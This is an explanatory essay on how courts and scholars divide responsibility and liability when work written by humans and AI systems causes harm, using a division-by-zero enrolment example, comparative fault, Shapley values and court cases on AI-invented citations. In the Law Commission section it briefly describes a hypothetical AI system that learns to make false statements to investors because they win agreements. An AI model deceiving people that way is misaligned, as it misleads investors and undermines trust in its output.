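# Attributing responsibility for harms in mixed human and AI authored work

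## Authorship, cause, responsibility and liability in joint human and AI work

People increasingly write programs, draft documents and make decisions with AI systems. A mixed work is code, text or a decision to which both a person and an AI system contributed. When a mixed work injures someone or costs them money, a court, an employer or an insurer has to decide who answers for it. The question "who did this?" then covers several separate issues that are easy to confuse.

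Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, distinguishes authorship, cause, responsibility and liability using a hypothetical software failure. A programmer asks a large language model, an AI model that can write prose and code, to add a feature to an enrolment program. The model's code contains the expression 1/0, a division by zero, which a computer cannot carry out. The programmer skims the diff (the list of lines added and removed) and approves it. During enrolment the program reaches the expression and fails, so a student cannot enrol.

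### Four questions about one failure

The example stipulates that the model produced the faulty part. The programmer may have chosen the model, told it what to build and accepted the result, but for Camargo none of this makes the programmer the producer of an expression already in the diff. An investigator who starts from the finished program has a harder task, since different histories can lead to the same program and the record may be incomplete. The investigator is then left with authorship attribution, the inference of who or what produced a text or program from features of the work itself. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a survey, treats text that a person and a model wrote together as a separate problem from naming a human author, detecting machine-written text or identifying the model behind it.

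The harm had several causes. Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The enrolment program would not have failed without the expression. It also would not have failed if the programmer had read the change properly, if someone had run a test that reached the expression before release, or if nobody had asked for the feature. Courts therefore add a further condition. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes this condition as reasonable foreseeability, meaning that the harm must be a foreseeable result of what the defendant did or failed to do.

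Earlier studies found that ordinary people attribute more causality to whoever carries out an act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports consistent results from an experiment in which a person and an AI system swapped roles while making the same decision or giving the same instruction. Someone who thinks this way about the enrolment failure will probably name the model as the cause, but will still not know whether the programmer did anything wrong.

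Camargo holds that assigning responsibility means identifying a relevant contribution, a duty that applied, and evidence connecting the two. The programmer was supposed to review the change but skimmed it, and so is the obvious candidate for blame. But the employer may have expected one person to approve far more changes than anyone could read, in which case much of the blame moves to whoever organised the work. The approval shows only that someone with authority approved the change, not what that person understood. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, studied the documentation of four AI coding tools and the terms of seven providers, and found no record in the documented workflow that would show whether the user had done the checking the terms require.

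Programmers often distinguish authorship from responsibility. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), a study of programmers' own accounts, one programmer writes, "I still treat every line as my responsibility". Another admits to not reading most of the code. Camargo also cites a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, in which 30 participants felt less ownership of code as the AI's contribution grew, while their willingness to be accountable for it changed comparatively little. A programmer's promise to answer for every line has some value to a victim, but it isn't evidence that anyone read the code.

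Liability differs from authorship, cause and responsibility because the party that must pay may have done nothing wrong. *New tech, old law*, a commentary by the law firm Shoosmiths, relays the example of an NHS trust, a public healthcare body in England, that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because it cannot delegate its duty to protect the patient. It would probably then seek a contribution from the developer. A similar rule makes employers liable when their employees are careless at work. If a university runs the enrolment service and employs the programmer, it may have to pay for harm caused by the skimmed review.

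Small changes to the case can change one answer without changing the others. If the programmer had typed the expression and an AI reviewer had approved it, the producer would be the programmer instead of the model, but the student would still be unable to enrol and would complain to the same university. If the programmer had read the change carefully and missed a much subtler fault, the model would still be the producer and the approval would still be a cause, but the programmer would be much less to blame.

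### Code, text, decisions and the parties behind them

The enrolment program is an example of mixed code. For mixed text, the Law Commission gives the example of lawyers in many countries who have filed court documents containing AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist. In its example of a mixed decision, an AI system reads a scan, diagnoses a tumour and recommends chemotherapy, and a doctor has to decide whether to follow the recommendation. The human and AI contributions are harder to separate in a decision than in code or text, because there may be no document to examine, only a doctor's judgement influenced to an unknown degree by the recommendation.

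The parties usually form a chain. The developer is the company that builds the AI model or the product based on it. The operator is the person or organisation that starts an AI agent and gives it its task and permissions. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages, with limited human direction. The adopter signs, approves, publishes or acts on the mixed work as its own, and the victim suffers the harm. One party can hold two positions. If the coding model in the enrolment case works as an agent, the programmer is its operator and also becomes an adopter by approving the change. The university also adopts the code when it puts the program into service.

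Real chains are often longer. The Law Commission lists separate steps for collecting training data, training a general model, adapting it to a specific use, building software around it, testing it and monitoring it after release. Each step may be carried out by a different company in a different country, and some have more control than others. A healthcare provider can stop using a diagnostic tool at any time but may have had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the data has no contact with patients but may have strongly influenced what the tool does.

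### Negligence, strict liability and proof

Businesses along the chain usually settle by contract who bears which loss. A victim who has no contract with the party at fault has to rely on tort law, the rules on remedies for wrongful harm, and usually on negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a claimant must ordinarily prove in the United States: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it (for instance by acting carelessly), the claimant suffered a legally recognised injury, and the breach caused the injury. The student has a plausible case on carelessness and a weaker one on injury, because courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial loss. The claim would be much stronger if the same skimmed change had gone into the software of a drug pump and injured a patient.

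A defendant who took proper care is not negligent, however bad the outcome. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. The harm is probably foreseeable in the legal sense, since even a very small risk can count as foreseeable. But if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they may have breached no duty, in which case the family cannot recover damages from them in negligence.

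Strict liability applies regardless of how careful the defendant was. Its main form here is products liability, which lets a person hurt by a defective product recover damages from the commercial seller by proving that the product was defective when sold and that the defect caused the injury. One justification, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that a business can often bear or insure against the loss more easily than a consumer can.

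Strict product liability covers software in some jurisdictions but not in others. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises a July 2026 statement on English law by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal initiative. In the taskforce's view, strict product liability currently covers AI only inside physical goods such as robots. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers AI and other software, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault (Inside Privacy, 2026). The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, although Baird (2026) counted only three member states that had written it into national law by September.

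Under either kind of liability, the burden of proof, which is the obligation to prove the facts, generally falls on whoever starts the case, meaning the claimant in a civil case and the prosecution in a criminal one. The Open University's *Different levels of proof* gives the standard of proof for each. The claimant must show that their case is more likely than not to be true, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so that the court is sure of it.

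The civil standard of proof has an awkward effect when authorship is uncertain. Suppose no record of the enrolment program's history survives, and the model, the programmer and a colleague each have a one-in-three chance of having written the faulty expression. If liability depends on authorship, the student cannot show that any one of them more likely than not wrote it, so the claim fails against all three, even though one of them certainly did. Expert testimony on authorship might change these probabilities, if the court admits it.

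Criminal cases add a further obstacle because most offences require a state of mind such as knowledge or intent. The Law Commission describes a company whose AI system writes to investors without any human check and makes false statements because it has learned that they bring in more agreements. The authorship of the statements is clear, but nobody is guilty unless the prosecution proves that the company knew of the false statements, or that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably.

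### Why an AI system cannot bear a share

A legal person is an entity that can own property, owe obligations and be sued in its own name. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems to dogs, which can injure people but cannot bear responsibility for it, so an injured person has to claim against the owner or someone else.

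Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book at full price and apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) interprets the ruling as a refusal to recognise an AI system as a legal person.

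Suppose a court values the student's loss at $10,000 and assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the model, 30 per cent to the programmer and 10 per cent to the university, with each party owing only its own share. The student can collect $4,000 from the programmer and the university. Because the model has no money, the student bears the other $6,000 unless somebody else, such as the developer, pays it.

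California's AB 316 closes one route to that result by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The University of San Diego (2025) warned in a letter supporting the bill that injured people "would have no recourse" if such a defence were available. The statute is narrow, because claimants must still prove every element of their case. Defendants can also still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. Developers, operators and adopters can therefore still dispute which of them bears responsibility for the model's share of the harm.

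If a junior employee had carelessly written the division by zero, the university could be vicariously liable, meaning liable for the employee's carelessness without any fault of its own. Whittaker reports the taskforce's conclusion that an AI system's failures cannot create vicarious liability, because the system is not a legal person. Such liability can still arise from an employee's careless use of the system. A student who sues the university on this basis therefore has to find a careless human, most likely the programmer who skimmed the change.

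Legislators could make AI systems legal persons, as they have done with companies and, in New Zealand, with a river. The Law Commission notes that this might fill gaps in liability, but that developers might also use such a system to shield themselves from claims. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that an AI "person" cannot go to jail and may own nothing beyond what its creators gave it. Unless the law also required someone to fund or insure the system, the student could sue it too but would recover no more money.

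### Three views of who should answer

One view is that liability should follow each party's proven contribution to the harm. Another is that whoever signs, approves or publishes a mixed work should answer for it as their own. A third is that the company behind the AI system should answer for any harm the system's work causes. In the enrolment case, a court that assigned liability by contribution would have to divide the loss between those behind the model and those who let its code through. Under the approval rule, the claim would be against the programmer and the university, and under the company rule, it would be against the developer.

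Some of this disagreement is about fairness, but a good deal of it is about facts. Liability by contribution works only if investigators can reliably establish afterwards who or what produced each part, whether from writing style, detection software or activity logs. The case for holding the approver liable is strong if approvers have the time, skill and authority to catch the fault, and weak if approval is a formality. The case for holding the developer liable depends on whether it could have foreseen and prevented that kind of fault more easily than the system's users, and on whether a claimant can show that the fault came from the system.

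## The view that liability should follow each party's proven contribution

Supporters of liability by contribution argue that fairness requires people to pay only for the harm they caused. If a developer's model produces a fault that any attentive reader would have caught, and a programmer misses it by skimming the change, neither should bear the whole cost. The rule also rewards care, because a more careful party can expect to pay a smaller share. Courts already divide losses among careless people, so they would not have to invent the rule.

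### How courts divide a loss

Under comparative fault, a court gives each party at fault a percentage of the responsibility and divides the damages to match. The rule replaced contributory negligence, under which claimants who had also been careless usually recovered nothing. Edelman (2007), in *What Are We Comparing in Comparative Negligence?*, counted 46 American states that had adopted comparative fault. Its spread prompted the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, to produce the apportionment volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential statement of legal principles.

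Edelman reproduces a verdict form from Colorado that shows how the rule works. Jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent and whether that negligence was a proximate cause of the loss, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. They then answer the same two questions about the claimant. If every answer is yes, they divide 100 per cent of the negligence between the two parties. They state the total damages separately, and the judge multiplies that total by the defendant's share. If the damages are $1,000 and the defendant's share is 75 per cent, the defendant owes $750.

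A small difference in the split can determine whether a claimant recovers anything. In Colorado, a claimant with 50 per cent or more of the negligence recovers nothing. Suppose the enrolment failure costs the university $10,000, and the university has a valid negligence claim against the developer. It recovers $5,100 if jurors assign it 49 per cent of the fault for its skimmed review, but nothing if they assign it 50 per cent.

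The Restatement gives two factors for setting the percentages. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intent to cause harm. The other is "the strength of the causal connection" between that conduct and the harm. A comment adds that this strength depends on how remote the connection is, when each person acted, and how closely the harm matches the risk the person created. In the enrolment case, the programmer acted last before release, and a crash is the sort of harm that review is meant to prevent. The developer acted much earlier, when it trained and tested a general model, but it may have known far more about the model's typical mistakes. Under existing law, the percentages therefore depend on fault as well as cause, and a party can contribute a great deal to a harm without owing much for it.

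A jury has divided fault between a driver and the maker of driving software. In 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, through a Florida intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car hit a parked vehicle, killed a young woman standing beside it and badly injured her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the distracted driver was entirely at fault. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025) reports that the jury put 33 per cent of the blame on Tesla and most on the driver.

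CBT News reports that $200 million of the $243 million award was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victims, so the total is a poor guide to what a one-third share of liability costs. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the appeal as pending. The jurors knew who had been driving and which company had built Autopilot. A court dealing with code written by both humans and AI may have to establish the equivalent facts before it can divide liability.

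### A measure of causal contribution

Edelman points out that the Restatement leaves the "strength" of a causal connection undefined. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern offer an exact measure of something close to it. They begin with a familiar weakness of the "but for" test, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates with a forest fire. Lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, the test counts neither as a cause.

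Chockler and Halpern avoid this result by testing each act under altered circumstances. The lightning is a cause because, if the arsonist had dropped no match, the fire would have depended on the lightning. They then count how many alterations the test requires. An act's degree of responsibility is

1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that act alone decides the outcome. An act that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so N is 0 and each vote scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any single vote becomes decisive, so each vote scores 1/6.

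The original enrolment case has one defect and one approval. Removing either would have prevented the failure without any other change, so each scores 1.

Now suppose the change contains two independent defects. One makes the program reject the student's payment, and the other makes it reject the student's academic record. The program enrols a student only if both checks succeed, but both run and fail. Correcting one defect would have helped only if someone had also corrected the other, so N is 1 and each defect scores 1/2. The approval still scores 1, because refusing the change would have kept both defects out.

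The result would differ if the program had crashed at one defect before reaching the other. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, so Billy's throw scores 0, although his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. A defect that the program never reached would also score 0. An investigator therefore needs to know both what the code contained and what the program did when it failed.

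Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgements of responsibility better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

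### From scores to damages

The scores add up to 2 in both versions of the enrolment case, so if they were used as shares of the damages, the student would collect $20,000 for a $10,000 loss. Some philosophers would not object to the scores themselves. *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021) argues that there is no fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome, because one person's degree of responsibility does not depend on anyone else's. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, similarly argues that AI harms create an abundance of responsibility, whereas other scholars fear that nobody will be responsible. But the student's loss is fixed, so a court needs a further rule to divide it.

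One such rule divides each score by the total, so one defect and one approval each carry half the loss. Under this rule, the defect's share can fall even when the model does the same thing as before. If the employer begins requiring two approvals for every release and both reviewers skim the change, each approval scores 1, because either reviewer could have stopped the release. The total rises to 3, and the defect's share falls from a half to a third.

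Another rule uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. For every order in which the contributions could arrive one at a time, the rule assigns the whole loss to the contribution that completes the harm. Each contribution's share is its average over all the orders. The two defects and the approval can arrive in six orders. The approval completes the harm in the four where at least one defect comes before it, and each defect completes it in one. The approval's share is therefore 2/3 and each defect's is 1/6.

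| Contribution | Chockler and Halpern's score | Score divided by the total | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defect | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Second defect | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Approval | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On a $10,000 loss, whoever approved the work would owe $5,000 under one rule and about $6,667 under the other, even if everyone agreed on what each party did. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) apply the Shapley value to harms that had more causes than were needed to produce them. In a companion article, *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, they argue that a weighted version corresponds to the Restatement's procedure, which apportions by causation and then by responsibility. With one defect and one approval, weights of three to one would change an even split to 75 and 25 per cent.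 Choosing the weights still requires the same judgement about fault that jurors make now.

The scores also belong to events, and a court has to turn them into shares for people and companies. If the AI model wrote both defects, an analyst could treat them as two events with a score of 1/2 each or as one faulty change with a score of 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* acknowledges that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about how to model the situation, and opposing lawyers would presumably each present their own causal model.

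Chockler and Halpern do not present their measure as a formula for damages. They ask whether two people whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment should pay $50 each, and note that American law often lets the owner collect the full $100 from either of them. They also define a separate degree of blame, which averages an act's responsibility over the situations the person thought possible beforehand. Suppose the programmer believed that one change in a hundred contained a fault that could stop enrolment. The blame for approving this change unread is then 1/100. If a proper reading would have revealed the division by zero, the student's lawyer can reply that the programmer should have known about it, in which case the blame is 1. Chockler and Halpern analyse a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking its documented side effects in the same way.

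### Share of the text and share of the harm

Counting words or lines is a poor measure of a party's contribution to a harm. Suppose the enrolment program has 1,000 lines, and the model wrote only the one that divides by zero. The model's textual share is 0.1 per cent, but its line scores 1 for the failure, while the programmer's 999 lines did no harm. If the programmer had typed the faulty line and the model had written the rest, the model's share would be 99.9 per cent, even though its lines were harmless.

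Some contributions to a harm add no text. The failure depended on both the approval and the decision to release the program without a test, but neither added any code. Even software that could perfectly measure the AI-written share of a document would therefore not show what caused the harm. Likewise, if a lawyer writes twenty pages of a court filing and a model adds one invented case, responsibility for the error depends on who supplied the citation and who failed to check it.

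Quantity matters when the harm builds up with volume. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Under their basic measure, the two people are equally responsible. Many would hold the first more responsible, so Chockler and Halpern suggest giving some acts more weight. A comparable mixed work might be a campaign in which an AI agent sends 900 messages, a person sends 100, and together they overwhelm an office's inbox. Most of the failures discussed so far came from a single line, citation or recommendation, so the amount of surrounding text is irrelevant to them.

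### Objections

Some harms cannot be traced to a faulty part made by one contributor. Suppose the model writes a function that gives the enrolment fee in cents, and the programmer writes a payment check that expects dollars. The program then treats a $900 fee as $90,000 and rejects the student's payment. Either piece would have worked with code that used the same unit. Each piece scores 1, and even a complete record of who typed what would not show whose mistake it was, unless someone had specified the unit in advance.

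Camargo cites Tholander and Jonsson, who describe programming with generative AI as a practice in which intentions, authorship and control develop through interaction. He replies that an investigator can still trace a particular expression to a particular source. That is right for the division by zero, but tracing doesn't help with the mismatched units. The Restatement's drafters saw the general difficulty and, according to Edelman, preferred to speak of shares of "responsibility" because shares of "causation" wrongly suggest that causes can divide an indivisible injury.

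A second difficulty is that someone else has to pay the model's share. In the earlier example, a court assigned 60 per cent of a $10,000 loss to the model, 30 per cent to the programmer and 10 per cent to the university. If the developer takes over the model's share, it owes $6,000. If the programmer takes it over as the model's user, the programmer owes $9,000 in total. If the court divides it between the programmer and the university in proportion to their fault, the programmer owes $7,500 in total and the university $2,500.

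AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, contains no rule for choosing among these results. The idea that everyone should pay for what they did cannot settle the choice either, because the disputed 60 per cent is for something none of them did directly. A court would need another principle, such as one based on who could most easily have prevented the fault or who profits from the model.

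The parties' failures may also be hard to compare. Edelman gives the example of a landlord who does a poor job of removing asbestos and a tenant who smokes and develops lung cancer. The landlord's failure is measured in dollars of building work and the tenant's in packs of cigarettes. He suggests that, where each party's care multiplies the effect of the other's, jurors should compare the percentages by which the parties fell short of the care required. Suppose a developer ran 75 of the 100 tests it should have run, and a programmer spent 5 minutes on a review that needed 20. Their shortfalls are 25 and 75 per cent, so they would bear 25 and 75 per cent of the loss. The method suits mixed code fairly well, since a fault reaches the public only if it gets past both the testing and the review. However, a court would have to decide how many tests or minutes would have been enough.

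Proving each party's contribution can also be expensive. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* cites several scholars who expect serious problems with evidence, because so many companies and technical systems contribute to one AI product. An expert who reconstructs the history of a program may charge more than the student lost. The passenger who relied on Air Canada's chatbot won only $812.02, and he would probably have given up if he had needed to prove how the chatbot produced its answer. Courts can shift some of this burden to defendants. Schachtman Law, a legal blog, describes how American claimants once had to show each defendant's share, until courts began to require defendants to show their own shares or risk liability for the whole loss.

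### Rough shares and the facts they rest on

Defenders of the view can reply that tort law has never demanded precise shares. In the UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus into the path of a car travelling at about 50 mph. The trial judge put her share of responsibility at 90 per cent, an appeal court reduced it to 70, and the Supreme Court reduced it to 50. Lord Reed wrote that no court could reach "an apportionment which is demonstrably correct", because judges have to weigh how blameworthy each party was and how much each contributed to the damage, and they cannot measure either precisely. He called the exercise "somewhat rough and ready" and accepted that different judges could reasonably reach different answers.

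Juries and judges would divide the enrolment loss as roughly as they divide the cost of a road accident, but the result might still be fairer than making one party pay for everything. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects the view because no formula produces the right percentages.

It is a weaker reply to the problem of proof. The three courts in *Jackson* disagreed about how to weigh the facts, but nobody disputed the facts on appeal. The trial judge had found how fast the driver was going, how fast he should have been going, and that the girl would have escaped with another 1.12 seconds. Rough judgment was needed only after he had established who did what. If nobody knows whether the model, the programmer or a colleague wrote the faulty line, a court has no conduct to weigh.

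Liability by contribution therefore requires evidence of which part of the work led to the harm, which person or system more likely than not produced that part, and what each human party knew or should have known about it. An estimate that a model wrote about a third of the program would show none of this. The evidence also has to be roughly as good for every party. An approval usually carries a name and a date, but there may be no record of who or what wrote a given line, so a court that counted only proven contributions could hold the programmer liable for approving the code without holding anyone liable for the defect in it.

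## The view that whoever signs, approves or publishes the work should answer for it

Approvals are usually easier to trace than authorship, which favours holding the adopter responsible. In the enrolment case, the student would have to prove only that the programmer approved the change and that the change made the program fail. No expert would need to work out who wrote the division by zero, and the defendants could not prolong the case by arguing about authorship.

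Supporters also think it is fair to hold the adopter responsible. The programmer had the last chance to stop the fault, whatever went wrong earlier in the model's training or testing. The university saves money by using a model instead of hiring more programmers, so it has a weak complaint about paying when the code fails. Adopters who expect to pay also have a reason to read what they approve, or to stop using tools whose work they cannot check.

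Courts have long applied a version of this rule to the documents lawyers file. Judges now have many occasions to use it because AI tools sometimes invent legal citations.

### The signature on a court filing

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without a lawyer, to sign every paper submitted to the court. Anyone who presents a paper certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in law and its factual claims have evidence behind them. A judge can reprimand or fine someone who breaks the rule.

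Judges often describe this duty as a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", a phrase from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989). Ray LeFlore, a lawyer, had signed papers accusing his client's opponents of forgery without investigating properly. Justice Scalia wrote that a signing lawyer cannot leave the checking to "some trusted subordinate", because the signature means that the lawyer has applied his own judgment. In *Business Guides*, the Court held that a client who signs a paper has the same duty. On this reasoning, a lawyer may let a language model draft a brief but must personally judge whether the brief is sound.

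Although the signer's duty is nondelegable, Rule 11 is closer to negligence than to strict liability, so the signer does not guarantee every sentence. Under the committee notes, judges should consider how much time the signer had and whether the signer had to depend on a client for the facts. Good faith alone, which the notes call the "empty-head pure-heart" excuse, is not enough. A lawyer who cites an invented case will rarely have a good excuse, because searching for a case is quick.

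The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which would also be true if one of the lawyers had made the cases up.

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer, Stephen Aarons, in contempt over a brief that contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. Aarons was appealing a client's murder conviction and had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The false testimony included statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt. Aarons called it an honest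 mistake and said he had not understood how far AI could invent facts. The court accepted that ChatGPT had produced the false testimony but still held Aarons responsible. It fined him $5,000 for failing to verify the brief and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board.

The fine did nothing for the client, Oscar Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence and whose appeal has passed to a public defender. Rule 11 has the same limitation, since its sanctions may go no further than deterrence requires and, under its notes, any money should ordinarily go to the court. The filing cases are good evidence that judges can hold a signer to account without investigating authorship, but weaker evidence about who should compensate a victim.

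### Expert reports with invented sources

An expert's report is evidence, so a judge who finds invented sources in one has to decide whether to trust the rest. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the Stanford professor Jeff Hancock gave a declaration supporting a Minnesota law against political deepfakes. It cited two articles that did not exist and misattributed a third. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains that Hancock had put the word "cite" in brackets as a reminder to add sources later, and GPT-4o filled the gaps with inventions. He knew and agreed with the claims, and had meant to cite his own article for one of them.

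The judge excluded Hancock's declaration because, as Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* reports, its errors had undermined his credibility. She did not have to decide how much of the error was his, which a court dividing responsibility by contribution would have trouble deciding. She also accepted that the state's lawyers had not known about the fake citations. She still reminded them of their own duty under Rule 11, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses* (2025).

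NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* describes a Tacoma case in which the plaintiff's lawyer admitted that she had helped prepare the expert reports and that two AI tools had generated the inaccurate citations in them. The experts had apparently not checked the citations. The court sanctioned the lawyer in July 2026. In August, the judge excluded one expert's report, found too little evidence left to support the plaintiff's claims, and dismissed them permanently.

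The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* describes the opposite outcome in litigation over the drug valsartan, where an expert named Sawyer had cited ten false references. The plaintiffs argued that the errors were mostly in a two-page background section. The defendants replied that Sawyer had testified that a nonexistent article was real and that he had reviewed it. They added that nobody had identified the AI tool he used. Thomas Vanaskie, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle such questions, admitted the report because he considered its scientific method otherwise reliable. He left the defence to question Sawyer about the citations at trial. The defendants appealed, but the district judge had by then decided the case in their favour and treated the appeal as moot.

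Hancock's three false references led to exclusion and Sawyer's ten did not, so the number of false references does not explain these results. One possible explanation is that Hancock's declaration concerned a preliminary injunction, which a judge decides without a jury, while Sawyer could expect to be cross-examined in front of a jury.

The extent of AI use explains little about the rulings either. Greenberg Traurig compares two experts who each used a chatbot to double-check their conclusions. In *Ferlito*, the expert had first written his report from decades of experience, and the judge let him testify. In *Weber*, the expert could not recall his prompts or explain the chatbot's sources, and the court rejected his valuation, which it also found speculative. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, where a language model had garbled a reference to a real article while formatting it, the judge struck only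 the affected paragraph. In most of these cases, the judges were asking how much of the report the expert could still defend.

### Whether penalties make signers check

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In Britain, Lee had counted 100 suspected or confirmed cases by late October (2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it misses any filing that nobody caught (*AI Hallucination Cases*).

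The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he had logged 117 in the fourth by the time Robert wrote. He mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right, developers have reduced the problem more than the threat of punishment has, which counts against the claim that the adopter is the best person to prevent the harm.

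His explanation is hard to reconcile with the results in *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026). They gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented citations fell from about 25 per cent in early models to 1.23 per cent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. Their experiment ended with models from late 2025, so later models may explain the decline in cases. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may be commenting less often on a familiar problem.

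Nobody can say how much of the decline is due to sanctions. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* notes that American courts do not report their sanctions centrally, which makes it impossible to compare how well different penalties work. Penalties also vary. About 28 per cent of incidents had led to warnings and 19 per cent to monetary penalties, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). One New York judge described fines of $1,500 to $5,000 as typical, but a federal court in Oregon imposed $15,500, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that only told a lawyer to take more care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions.

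Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried to make penalties predictable by setting a fine for each false citation and quotation. ComplexDiscovery reports that a brief with at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations should have cost its author at least $16,500, but the court capped the fine at $10,000 because he had adopted new checking procedures. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and found that delay, concealment and blame-shifting after an error often affected how severe the consequences were, so a lawyer who blames the software for a fake citation may face a harsher penalty.

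In scientific publishing, where people put their names to their work but don't face fines from a judge, a named author evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations were invented in 2025 alone. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

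### Contracts that assign responsibility to the user

AI companies have written this view into their contracts. In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) analysed 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. The documents typically give users the rights to the output and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

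Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to indemnify them, meaning to cover the company's losses, for various third-party claims arising from the users' work. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater. If the programmer in the enrolment case had paid $60 under such terms and owed the university $10,000, the programmer could recover at most $100 from the company. OpenAI offers some business customers protection against claims over output, but not if they ignored or switched off the relevant safety features.

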